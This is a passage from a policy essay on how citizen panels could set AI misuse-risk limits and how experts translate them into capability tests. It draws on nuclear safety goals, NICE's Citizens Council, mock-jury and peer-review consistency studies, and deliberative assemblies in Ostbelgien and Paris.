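A translator cannot avoid these choices by copying another industry. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. The United Kingdom treats one in 10,000 as unacceptable and one in a million as acceptable for the transport of dangerous substances. Heron's imaginary panel has therefore set its limit at one in 10,000, the level the United Kingdom treats as unacceptable.

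### A worked example with invented numbers

The added risk depends on how many people try to carry out an attack and how much Heron improves their chances. When the probabilities are small,

added risk per year ≈ attempts per year × (success rate with Heron − success rate without it)

If one group a year makes a serious attempt and uses Heron, the panel's limit allows Heron to raise the chance of success by at most one in 10,000.

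The next step is to connect the success rate to something a verifier can measure. Suppose an attack involves five difficult steps, all of which must go right, and that a chemistry graduate without AI gets each one right 10% of the time. The success rate without Heron is

0.1⁵ = 0.00001, or one in 100,000

With Heron, it may rise to 0.00011. If *q* is the chance of getting each step right with Heron's help, then

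*q*⁵ ≤ 0.00011, so *q* ≤ 0.16

The verifier can now test Heron by giving graduates harmless problems that resemble the five steps and letting them use Heron with its filter on. Heron fails if the graduates solve more than 16% of the problems.

Now suppose the graduates solve 20%. The verdict depends on the assumed number of attempts:

| Attempts per year | Highest success rate allowed per attempt | Highest score allowed | Heron, at 20% |
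|---|---|---|---|
| One every ten years | About 1 in 1,000 | 25% | Passes |
| One | About 1 in 9,000 | 16% | Fails |
| Ten | 1 in 50,000 | 11% | Fails |

The panel's sentence is the same in every row. In this formula, assuming ten times as many attempts has the same effect as making the limit ten times stricter. Members might spend a weekend arguing over whether to accept one in 10,000 or one in 100,000, and an analyst could then undo their decision by changing an estimate that nobody can verify. Sensible people could easily disagree by a factor of ten about how many groups will try to make a nerve agent, so this could happen even if the analyst is honest. Some groups might also try only because Heron exists.

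Sampling error requires another choice. If the graduates attempt 300 steps, and each attempt is independent, a verifier that wants 95% confidence that the true score is below 16% can pass only models that score about 13% or less. A verifier that relies on its best estimate would pass a model at 16%. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) argues for a margin of safety, and for caution when data are scarce. Its call for "good, not perfect" thresholds seems right, but someone still has to choose the size of the margin.

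The example shows that measuring a risk already involves deciding how cautious to be about unknown numbers. This complicates a division of labour that *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) takes from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy the technologist's job ends with measuring the risk, and society decides how much to accept. Khlaaf and West, who write mainly about military AI, complain that AI companies have taken over society's decision. Their complaint has force, but giving that decision to citizens would not be enough, because it would leave the choices about caution to the people who measure the risk.

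### The nuclear safety goals of 1986

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) carried out a similar translation after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. According to its timeline, the NRC published draft safety goals for comment in February 1982 and a trial version in March 1983, spent two years evaluating the goals, and issued the final statement in August 1986. The draft drew on public workshops, but the commissioners, who are presidential appointees, made the decision, so the goals are a precedent for translating a limit but not for letting lay people choose one.

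They run from a general aim to figures for a single reactor:

| Level | Content |
|---|---|
| Aim | People living near a plant should bear no significant extra risk to life or health |
| Share of background risk | A reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of prompt death from other accidents, and the plant's operation no more than 0.1% to the risk of fatal cancer from other causes |
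| Yearly risk to one person | About five in 10 million for prompt death and two in a million for cancer |
| Condition of the reactor | Less than one chance in 10,000 a year of severe damage to the core, and one in 100,000 of a large early release of radioactivity |

The NRC wrote the two 0.1% objectives into the policy statement itself. The yearly figures are 0.1% of ordinary death rates. About five in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year at the time, and 0.1% of that is five in 10 million.

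The last row is the one engineers can use. They cannot observe a one in 10 million risk to a neighbour, but they can estimate how often pumps, valves and power supplies will fail, and which combinations of failures would damage the core. The link back to the neighbour needs another assumption. If a large early release happens once in 100,000 years, the prompt-death objective holds only when such a release gives a typical neighbour less than a one in 20 chance of dying:

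0.0000005 ÷ 0.00001 = 0.05

Specialists in weather, radiation and evacuation can check whether that is realistic.

Even here, technical choices changed how strict the goals were. As Koessler and colleagues report, the 1983 version averaged the cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles of a plant, while the 1986 statement used ten miles. Most people within 50 miles live far from the reactor and face little danger, so the wider circle would have made the same plant look safer.

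The NRC also considered a guideline that a large radioactive release should happen less than once in a million years of a reactor's operation. According to NRC (1998), the agency's staff stopped work on the guideline in 1993 because it would have been much stricter than the health objectives it was supposed to serve. They found this by working backwards from the proposed test to the risk it implied. A citizen panel on AI could ask for the same check.

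Yearly averages caused a different problem, because they can hide short periods of higher risk. According to another NRC (1998) document, risk can be substantially higher while operators have lowered the coolant level during a shutdown, for example. A yearly average for Heron could likewise hide a dangerous fortnight after users discover a way round its filter.

An advisory committee recommended that the NRC make preventing core damage a fundamental safety goal, with a figure of one in 10,000 (NRC 2000). The commissioners refused to make it a fundamental goal, and had the staff write into the policy that safety goals are "goals" and not limits. The policy statement was never a regulation, though it shaped the guidelines for deciding when existing plants must make safety improvements. This left the NRC free to depart from its own figures. A panel that wants a binding limit would give up some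 of that freedom, so it would need to be more confident that the technical tests reflect the limit it chose.

It would also have less evidence to work with than there is for reactors. Reactors of the same design are similar, and operators have recorded decades of equipment failures, but whether Heron leads to an attack depends partly on what strangers intend to do.

### NICE's Citizens Council

The NRC had experts choose both the limit and the tests. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service in England on which treatments are worth their cost, came closer to the division proposed for AI. In 2002 it set up a Citizens Council of 30 lay people to supply value judgements that experts then applied. The organisers selected members from applicants to reflect the population, so this was not a true lottery.

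The council met for a few days at a time to discuss general questions, such as whether a patient's age should matter or whether the health service should spend more on people in immediate danger of dying. It did not decide on individual drugs. NICE used the council's reports when it wrote *Social Value Judgements*, a set of principles that its expert committees applied to individual treatments.

NICE could decline the council's advice. In 2006 most members supported some form of "rule of rescue", under which the health service would exceed its normal spending limits to save an identifiable person's life. NICE did not adopt it, reasoning that the money would have to come from other patients who could not be identified. That argument is respectable, but it rests on the kind of value judgment the council was set up to advise on.

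What happened to the council's view on severity shows how much can change in translation. In 2008 most members wanted NICE's committees to take the severity of an illness into account. This gave the committees a direction but no number. NICE introduced numbers for severity in 2022, when it began to multiply the health benefit of a treatment by 1.2 for severe conditions and by 1.7 for the most severe. With the upper limit of £30,000 per year of healthy life that NICE normally used at that time, the larger weight allowed it to pay up to

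£30,000 × 1.7 = £51,000

NICE chose the weights largely so that the new rule would cost about as much as the one it replaced, which had favoured end-of-life treatments. The citizens who had said that severity mattered never voted on the weights.

By then the council had stopped meeting. It had met less often in the 2010s, and NICE later replaced it with NICE Listens, which brings together a new group of the public for each topic. NICE had set the council's questions, decided what to do with its answers and controlled whether it met again. A statute could protect an AI panel from this by guaranteeing its existence and budget, and by letting it demand a reply when officials departed from its judgement.

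The precedent is still partly encouraging, because lay people discussed hard questions about the value of life for more than a decade, and experts found many of their answers usable. But the committees received principles to weigh, which is easier than having to meet a numerical limit.

### How developers and experts set thresholds now

No developer appears to have gone all the way from a public limit to a test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn mainly from older high-risk industries. Almost all scored zero for seeking outside guidance or public input on how much risk to accept. Google DeepMind scored 10% for mentioning research and industry forums.

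None of the 12 companies stated its risk tolerance as a likelihood combined with a severity. xAI came fairly close on severity, specifying more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse, but gave no probability. No company set a measurable standard for safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get past a filter. Stelling and colleagues judged written commitments rather than behaviour, and some companies, including Anthropic, have since rewritten their frameworks. The study's findings still suggest that a panel would fill a gap rather than overrule an earlier public decision.

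Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must set criteria for accepting risk and apply them with a safety margin. Ziosi and colleagues explain that the margin should allow for improvements to the model after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out its full abilities, and safeguards that fail. They find that companies often leave the margin out.

The code lets a company express its estimates as a range of probabilities and a range of costs, or in words, such as calling a risk "moderate" or describing it as unlikely with a high impact. Words can be more honest than invented numbers, but a panel that set a limit of "one in 10,000" could not tell whether a company that answered "moderate" had complied. The company also writes its own criteria, so the code governs how companies turn a limit into technical tests but does not set a public limit.

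Experts seem to dislike leaving this to companies. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Oxford, the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 to rate 98 statements from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement).

| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |
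| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| Panels of stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| The public should contribute to setting thresholds | 0.66 |
| Conflicts of interest can affect the process | 1.54 |
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions about release | 1.22 |
| Risk thresholds should help set capability thresholds | 0.56 |
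| Exceeding a risk threshold should trigger a strict rule, such as no release | 0.00 |

The stakeholder panels in the third row would include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people, so the score does not show support for a panel chosen by lot. Survey respondents gave the public the least support of the six groups listed as possible contributors, and some doubted that people without technical knowledge could help much. The question did not separate setting a limit from designing a test, a distinction that supporters of citizen panels rely on.

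The zero in the last row is awkward for anyone who wants a panel's limit to bind. Schuett and colleagues attribute it mainly to the poor state of risk estimation. A panel could respond by making the capability threshold binding and using the risk limit to justify it. Once everyone had agreed to the 16% score, Heron would pass or fail on the test, and a developer whose model failed could not reopen the argument about attempts per year.

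Of the 379 people invited, 166 responded to the survey. Many were from the OECD's own network, and not all answered every question. The survey predates the break-ins and suspensions of 2026, which may have changed some respondents' views.

### When a test runs out

The tests that translate a panel's limit also become outdated as models improve. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, updated in May 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Testers call this saturation, meaning that the strongest models do so well on the available tasks that the results no longer show how strong they are.

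If a panel had ruled that models with a horizon above 24 hours must work under human supervision, METR could not have told whether a model was under the limit at 20 hours or over it at 40. If horizons doubled every four months, a model at 16 hours would have a successor at the 24-hour limit about ten weeks later.

Harder tasks would help, but they are expensive because testers need people to do them first. If a new set had 50 tasks of about 40 hours each, and three people attempted each one, the testers would pay for about 6,000 hours of skilled work, or about three years of one person's full-time work. Models might soon become too capable for the new set to measure.

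The measurements can also change while the models stay the same. In March 2026 METR corrected an assumption in its statistics, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. A model measured at 26 hours would have dropped to about 21, below the imaginary limit. METR was right to make the correction, but a panel would want someone to tell it that this had changed which models passed.

Once a test is saturated, the panel's limit remains in force but can't be applied. If the law fails a model only when a test shows it has crossed the threshold, every later model will pass. If the developer must show that its model is below the threshold, every later model will be blocked, including harmless ones. The second default gives developers a reason to pay for harder tests and is consistent with how safety cases work. But it could also delay a useful model for months because there aren't enough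 hard test tasks. Citizens can reasonably choose between these two mistakes, so the panel should set the default when it sets the limit.

Verifiers can fill some of the gap with other evidence, by watching people use the model on realistic work or studying incidents from its limited release. This evidence takes longer to collect and leaves more to judgement, so for a time the panel's criterion would work more like case-by-case approval.

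### Choosing the translator

Four bodies could plausibly turn the panel's limit into a test:

| Translator | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Knows the model best and can start early | Picks assumptions that its own model meets |
| A government agency | Can use intelligence about attempted attacks | Bends to ministers, or keeps its reasoning secret |
| The independent verifier | Has tested many models | Depends on developers for its income and would mark its own test |
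| Experts chosen by the panel | Answer to the people who set the limit | Rely on others for data, and lay members may struggle to choose them well |

The developer looks like the worst choice to write the tests, and the surveyed experts agree that companies should not set thresholds alone. The developer still has to supply most of the facts about the model, though. The verifier is a better candidate, but if it both designs and applies the test, nobody else checks whether the test measures what the panel meant.

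An agency is best placed to estimate one crucial number, how many groups are trying to make chemical weapons. Only intelligence services have much idea, and they are unlikely to tell a panel of citizens. But secrecy makes it hard to challenge how the agency turns the panel's limit into tests, as the classified US benchmark for hacking ability already shows. The agency could publish a range, such as "between one attempt every five years and three a year", without revealing how it knows.

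The best arrangement is probably to split the work. The agency would estimate the threat, the developer would provide access to the model, and experts working for the panel would build the risk model and propose the passing score. The verifier would then run the test. As a further safeguard, Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors estimate different stages of an attack. Assessors who see only one stage would find it harder to adjust a figure to produce the final result they want.

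### Sending the finished test back to the panel

Members don't need to follow the algebra to check whether a test matches what they meant. The experts could explain plainly what the test would allow: "A model that scores 16% passes. If there is one attempt a year, we expect the model to cause one extra attack in 10,000 years. If there are ten, we expect one in 1,000 years." Members who had assumed the limit would hold for any number of attempts would see that it doesn't, and could ask for a lower cutoff.

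The panel could also decide in advance how cautious the experts should be. It might tell them to use an estimate of attempts that they think has only a one in ten chance of being too low. The panel would then make the value judgement about uncertainty, as it was appointed to do. Members could check the test against a few imaginary models. If it passes a model they would all refuse, or fails one they would all accept, then either the translation into a test is wrong or the limit's wording does not match what they wanted.

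A second team of experts could translate the same sentence without seeing the first team's work. If one team arrived at 16% and the other at 25%, the panel would learn how much of the result came from the experts rather than from its own decision. Two similar scores would be only mildly reassuring, since both teams may have learned the same methods and made the same mistakes.

This adds perhaps two meeting days for each limit and gives developers another chance to lobby. Sending every small change back to the members would also be wasteful. The verifier could replace leaked questions or fix a scoring error without consulting them, and report the change afterwards. The panel would need to meet again if the passing score changed, if a new estimate of the threat was several times higher or lower than the old one, or if the best models came close to the highest level the test could measure.

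## Whether successive panels would decide alike

Members of a standing panel serve fixed terms, so the people who reconsider Heron's 16% cutoff may not be the people who set it. If one panel refuses Heron in March and the next approves a near-copy in October, Heron's developer will ask why, and the only reason may be that the lottery selected different members.

### What chance alone would do

Suppose 55% of the public would approve Heron after hearing the evidence. A panel of 25 people drawn at random votes by simple majority, and for the moment nobody influences anybody else. The chance that at least 13 members vote yes is

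*P* = Σ C(25, *k*) × 0.55ᵏ × 0.45²⁵⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.694, adding up *k* = 13 to 25

where C(25, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* members out of 25. Two panels agree if both approve or both refuse, so the chance of agreement is

*P*² + (1 − *P*)² = 0.694² + 0.306² ≈ 0.575

At 57.5%, the two panels do only slightly better than two tossed coins, which match half the time. The same calculation gives different answers for other panels and other models:

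| Members | Public support for the model | Votes needed | One panel approves | Two panels agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 55% | Simple majority | 69% | 57.5% |
| 101 | 55% | Simple majority | 84% | 74% |
| 25 | 70% | Simple majority | 98% | 97% |
| 25 | 55% | Two-thirds | 13% | 77% |
| 25 | 67% | Two-thirds | 54% | 50% |

Successive panels would agree more often if they were larger, but agreement rises slowly with size. If 55% of the public supported a proposal, two panels would need about 375 members each to reach the same decision 95% of the time. Balancing members by age, sex, region and education makes agreement more likely only if those traits predict what people think about AI.

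Panels disagree mostly about close cases, since panels of 25 nearly always agree about a model that 70% of the public would approve. Under a two-thirds rule, panels agree more often about Heron because they almost always refuse it. But the rule also creates new close cases, because a model that two-thirds of the public supports passes or fails by luck.

Discussion could raise or lower these figures. If both panels hear the same strong argument and support rises from 55% to 65% in each, they agree 89% of the time. If discussion mostly moves members towards whichever side started ahead, agreement stays at 57.5%, but two panels might vote 22–3 in opposite directions, each sure of its answer. If one persuasive member carries everyone, the outcome depends on the view of one randomly chosen person, and agreement falls to 50.5%.

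### Experiments with repeated decisions

Two citizens' juries on AI, described in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021), come closest to a citizen panel in their membership. Eighteen people in Manchester and 18 in Coventry spent five days on the same questions, with the same presentations and facilitators, choosing between AI systems that explain their decisions and more accurate ones that do not. The two juries voted similarly on stroke diagnosis, kidney transplants and criminal justice. On recruitment, 14 of Coventry's 18 jurors chose the middle of the three systems on offer, but Manchester's jurors split evenly between all three and would have reached no clear decision.

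An earlier pair of 17-person juries considered who should have access to patients' records. *Investigating the Extent to Which Patients Should Control Access to Patient Records* (Tully, Bozentko and colleagues, 2018) reports that 33 of the 34 jurors supported using the records for research. Both juries gave similar reasons, but one was keener on sharing and the other wanted patients to have more control. Successive AI panels might likewise agree that Heron needs a filter but disagree about how good it must be. In both studies, the organisers recruited jurors mostly through a job website, and the results were not binding.

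Mock criminal juries offer more repetitions of a yes-or-no question. In the Scottish Government's *Scottish jury research*, 64 juries (863 people in all) each watched one of two filmed trials with deliberately balanced evidence. Seven juries could not decide within 90 minutes. Among the rest, two juries picked at random from those that watched the same trial would agree about 75% of the time for the rape trial and 81% for the assault trial, counting Scotland's "not proven" verdict as an acquittal. The juries varied in size and voting rule, so they were not exact repeats, and they judged a past event rather than a future risk.

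The Scottish study gives some support to the idea that discussion favours the side that starts ahead. Of the 32 juries that decided by simple majority, 30 returned the verdict that most of their members had favoured beforehand. The other 32 needed a near-unanimous vote, either 10 out of 12 or 13 out of 15. Six of those started with a majority for conviction, but only one convicted and the other five deadlocked. A deadlocked AI panel would block the model, so a very strict voting rule would make panels' decisions consistent mainly by leading them to refuse models.

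NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice sent about a tenth of its submitted papers to two committees working independently. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers in 2014. In 2021 they disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023). Committees that accepted papers at random, at the same rate, would have disagreed on 35% of them.

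Agreement was much lower on accepted papers, as one committee rejected about half of those the other accepted. The overall agreement rate was higher because both committees rejected the same 580 papers, many of them presumably weak. Acceptance was the rarer decision and the harder one to reproduce. On a panel that approves nine models in ten, refusal would be the rarer decision, so developers would have good statistical grounds for complaining about refusals, the decisions they most want to overturn.

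For 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous. Reviewers could also flag papers that raised ethical concerns, a task closer to a safety panel's. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other 22, with only three in common. Beygelzimer and colleagues attribute the small overlap to uncertainty about what to flag, which written criteria might reduce.

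The NeurIPS reviewers were specialists choosing the best papers for a selective conference. A safety panel would have no quota and far more time per case. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that about half of the variation in reviewers' scores, after adjusting for how generous each reviewer was, came from opinions that other reviewers did not share. A panel of 25 would average out more of this variation than three or four reviewers would.

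Cortes and Lawrence also warn against valuing consistency for its own sake, since two committees that accepted papers by their number of references would agree perfectly but choose badly. They suggest some variation may be useful because it prevents committees from always rejecting the same kind of good paper.

That argument works less well for dangerous models. Suppose developers submit three near-copies of a model that ought to fail, and any one panel has a 20% chance of wrongly approving it. If all panels decide alike, the chance that at least one copy gets through is 20%. If they decide independently, it is

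1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%

Inconsistent panels would make the same expected number of wrong approvals as consistent ones, but they make a disaster more likely if a single release is enough to cause one.

### Juries that had to name a sum

Experiments on punitive damages, the money a jury can order a defendant to pay as punishment, are more relevant to criteria set in advance. *Assessing Punitive Damages (with Notes on Cognition and Valuation in Law)* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1998) found that people agreed fairly well on how outrageous a defendant's behaviour was and how much punishment it deserved, but that their dollar awards were erratic.

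*Deliberating about Dollars* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 2000) reports that deliberation made awards even less predictable in a study of more than 500 mock juries drawn from over 3,000 citizens. Deliberation also raised the awards, apparently because arguments for a larger sum persuade people more easily than arguments for a smaller one. When the juries rated severity on a fixed scale instead, discussion pushed high ratings up and low ratings down.

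Members do not have to choose a number to approve or refuse a model, so these findings provide little evidence about whether panels would vote alike. Choosing a risk limit is much closer to setting damages. Members may agree that a chemical attack would be terrible and still have no natural way to choose between limits of one in 10,000 and one in a million. If the dollar experiments are a guide, two panels with the same values could set limits a hundred times apart. Showing members the limits for dams, aircraft and chemical plants would give them a scale to work from, though whoever selected the examples would influence the limit they chose.

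### What keeps courts consistent

Criminal juries usually give no reasons, and one jury's verdict does not bind the next. Most of the consistency in courts comes from judges and staff, who stay while jurors change. A citizen panel would need equivalents of four things that these judges and staff provide.

Written reasons let a later court see why an earlier one decided as it did. Panel members would have to finish writing their reasons before leaving, since nobody could easily question them afterwards. They should record the minority's view and which facts mattered most, for example that Heron's drug discoveries outweighed a weak filter. The HFEA, the UK's fertility regulator, already publishes minutes of this kind.

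Precedent means that a court follows an earlier ruling on the same legal point, usually by a higher court, unless the cases differ in a relevant way. New panel members might resent being bound by strangers who were no more expert than they are. A weaker rule, which let them depart from an earlier decision if they explained why in writing, would suit them better.

When lower courts differ on a point, a higher court can settle it on appeal. Judges could check whether a panel followed its procedure, but if they also ruled on how much risk is acceptable, citizens would no longer have the final say. A panel of 101 former members could hear appeals instead, and by the calculation above its decisions would be more predictable than those of a panel of 25. The verifier would need a right of appeal as well as the developer, because if only the developer could appeal, appeals would overturn refusals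 but never approvals.

Court staff keep the records and remember how earlier cases went. A panel whose members all leave within a year or two would need such staff even more.

### Rotation in Ostbelgien and Paris

In Ostbelgien, the German-speaking part of Belgium, a permanent Citizens' Council of 24 people chooses topics for temporary citizens' assemblies and follows up on their recommendations. newDemocracy's *Eupen Model* (2019) describes the original proposal, in which a permanent body provides continuity and the people who set the agenda do not decide the content. A permanent secretary employed by the parliament draws the council's members by lot from former assembly members, according to Carnegie UK's *Deliberative Case Study The Ostbelgien Model* (2026).

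The council replaces its members gradually. *A New Wave of Deliberative Democracy* (Chwalisz, 2019) explains that eight of the 24 members were at first to leave every six months. A third now leave after each assembly, according to *The Ostbelgien Model* (Velghe, Bottin and colleagues, 2025). Newcomers can therefore ask those who remain what happened last time.

If 17 of the 25 members stayed on after the close vote on Heron and voted as they did before, the old and new panels would agree an estimated 77% of the time, compared with 57.5% if no members stayed. This gain disappears once all the original members have left, so gradual rotation spreads changes in the panel's decisions over a longer period but does not prevent them.

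A group that keeps the same members seems to decide fairly consistently. In *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021) reconvened the same online juries on similar cases, using new pseudonyms so that members did not realise they had met before. The juries were as consistent as individuals, though partly because discussion had strengthened the opinions most members started with.

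Paris replaces all 100 members of its Assemblée citoyenne about once a year. According to Mehr Demokratie's *Paris*, the second group finished in July 2024 and the third began that September. City staff keep the records from one group to the next. Ville de Paris' *Livret de suivi des mesures citoyennes* (2025) tracks the first group's measures more than two years after it stopped meeting.

Neither body regularly decides individual cases. The Paris assembly's tasks include questioning city councillors and evaluating a project or policy (Ville de Paris, 2024). Both bodies show that a panel can hand unfinished work to its successors, but neither has tested whether new members would follow an earlier panel's decision against a company with a lot of money at stake.

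The Ostbelgien assemblies do show that maintaining institutional memory takes work. Their early recommendations often repeated existing policy or were too vague to become law, so citizens were encouraged to explain their reasoning more fully. Velghe and colleagues also report that following up several assemblies at once overloaded the staff and the council, and the parliament cut the planned number from one to three a year to about one. A panel that decided a dozen cases a year would build up a much larger record of decisions.

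### Waiting for a friendlier panel

If a panel publishes its votes, a developer can work out which members are cautious and when they leave. If the developer waited six months for their replacements, rivals would probably overtake its model, but waiting three weeks at the end of a term would do little harm. A developer could also hurry an application through before a sympathetic panel breaks up.

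A developer could also exploit the order of applications, much as campaigning lawyers choose test cases. Suppose it has two models with the same weak filter, one for hospitals and one for everyone. It could apply for the hospital model first, win approval from members who are thinking about patients, and then cite that decision in favour of the other model.

A panel could reduce these advantages by tying the hearing date to an event the developer cannot easily move, such as the start of the verifier's tests. If the pool of members is large enough, officials could draw the panel for each case by lot after the application arrives. They could also send a developer that withdrew its application back to the same members if it reapplied within a year. These measures would not help much if the whole public is becoming more relaxed about AI, because delay would then improve a developer's chances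 before any panel.

### The people who remember

After five years, a panel's senior staff would have seen every case, while its current members might each have seen only a few. When Heron's successor arrives, someone has to say which earlier decisions resemble it. If the staff pick three approvals and leave out a refusal, they can tilt the vote without telling the members anything false.

Staff could do this without bad motives. Staff who drafted last year's reasons will naturally think them sound, and may present a departure from them as a mistake. Velghe and colleagues observe that formal procedures can weaken citizens' sense of control, because they come to believe they must stay within fixed boundaries.

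A public archive would help if the developer, its critics and the verifier could all search it and submit their own comparisons. Former members could brief new ones without staff in the room. The panel could also appoint its own chief of staff for a term that ends between rotations, so that no single group of members makes every appointment. New members would still depend on staff to some extent, as new ministers depend on permanent civil servants.

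### When a later panel should disagree

A second panel that reaches a different answer may be right. If users have found ways round the type of filter that Heron uses, or rivals already sell models with the same abilities, repeating the old decision would be a mistake. Values also change. After a chemical attack, the public might accept far less risk, and a panel that ignored this would not be doing its job. Panels rotate partly so that their decisions can reflect such changes.

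Consistency therefore has to mean treating similar cases alike for as long as the reasons still hold. A panel that departs from an earlier decision could say whether the evidence or circumstances have changed, or whether its members weigh the same facts differently. The last explanation is legitimate, but members would also give it if the lottery had merely produced a different mix of people.

Giving the same file to two panels at the same time would help to separate these explanations, because neither new evidence nor a shift in public values could account for a split. The NeurIPS organisers did this with papers. When two committees disagreed, the organisers accepted the paper unless it had a fatal flaw, whereas a split between safety panels would presumably lead to the model being refused or a larger panel being called. The main difficulty is the small number of cases. If three of 12 duplicated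 cases produced a split, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 5% to 57%. Organisers would need to add old or invented cases to learn much.

### Whether precedent turns decisions into criteria

Panels tend to treat past approvals as rules even when they don't have to, and binding precedent would require them to. The first panel to approve a model with Heron's chemistry skills would in effect decide for every similar model after hearing from only one applicant, giving that applicant more influence over the rule than its rivals.

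A panel could let rivals and critics comment whenever a decision is likely to guide later ones. It could also follow precedent unless members give reasons for rejecting it, which would keep some of the flexibility that case-by-case approval is meant to provide but lose some predictability.

Setting criteria in advance does not ensure that successive panels decide alike, because new members can rewrite the criteria. In a mild example from Paris, the third group of the citizens' assembly drafted *De nouveaux pouvoirs pour décider des Parisiennes et Parisiens*, a resolution that changed how the city involves citizens in decisions, and the city council adopted it. New members of an AI panel may also want to make changes of their own. One vote to loosen a criterion would affect every later model, so the chance selection of members would matter more than when a panel rules on a single model.

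Criteria do have the advantage that the old text stays in force until someone changes it, and a legislature can make changes harder. Suppose five successive panels of 25, each entirely new, vote once on the same amendment. The chance that it passes at some point depends heavily on the rule:

| Public support for the amendment | One panel, simple majority | One panel, two-thirds | Two panels in a row, simple majority |
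|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 84% | 8% | 28% |
| 55% | More than 99% | 51% | 85% |

Under a simple majority, an amendment that most people oppose would probably pass eventually. The two-thirds rule nearly prevents this, but it also blocks a popular amendment about half the time. Requiring two panels in a row to agree falls between these two rules. Sweden amends its constitution in a similar way, with parliament voting twice and a general election in between.

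If a legislature required a two-thirds vote to loosen a criterion but only a simple majority to tighten it, chance differences between panels alone would make the criteria steadily stricter than the public wants over several terms. The legislature could instead let one panel tighten a criterion temporarily, with the change lapsing unless the next panel confirmed it. This would allow a quick response to a new danger without causing that drift.
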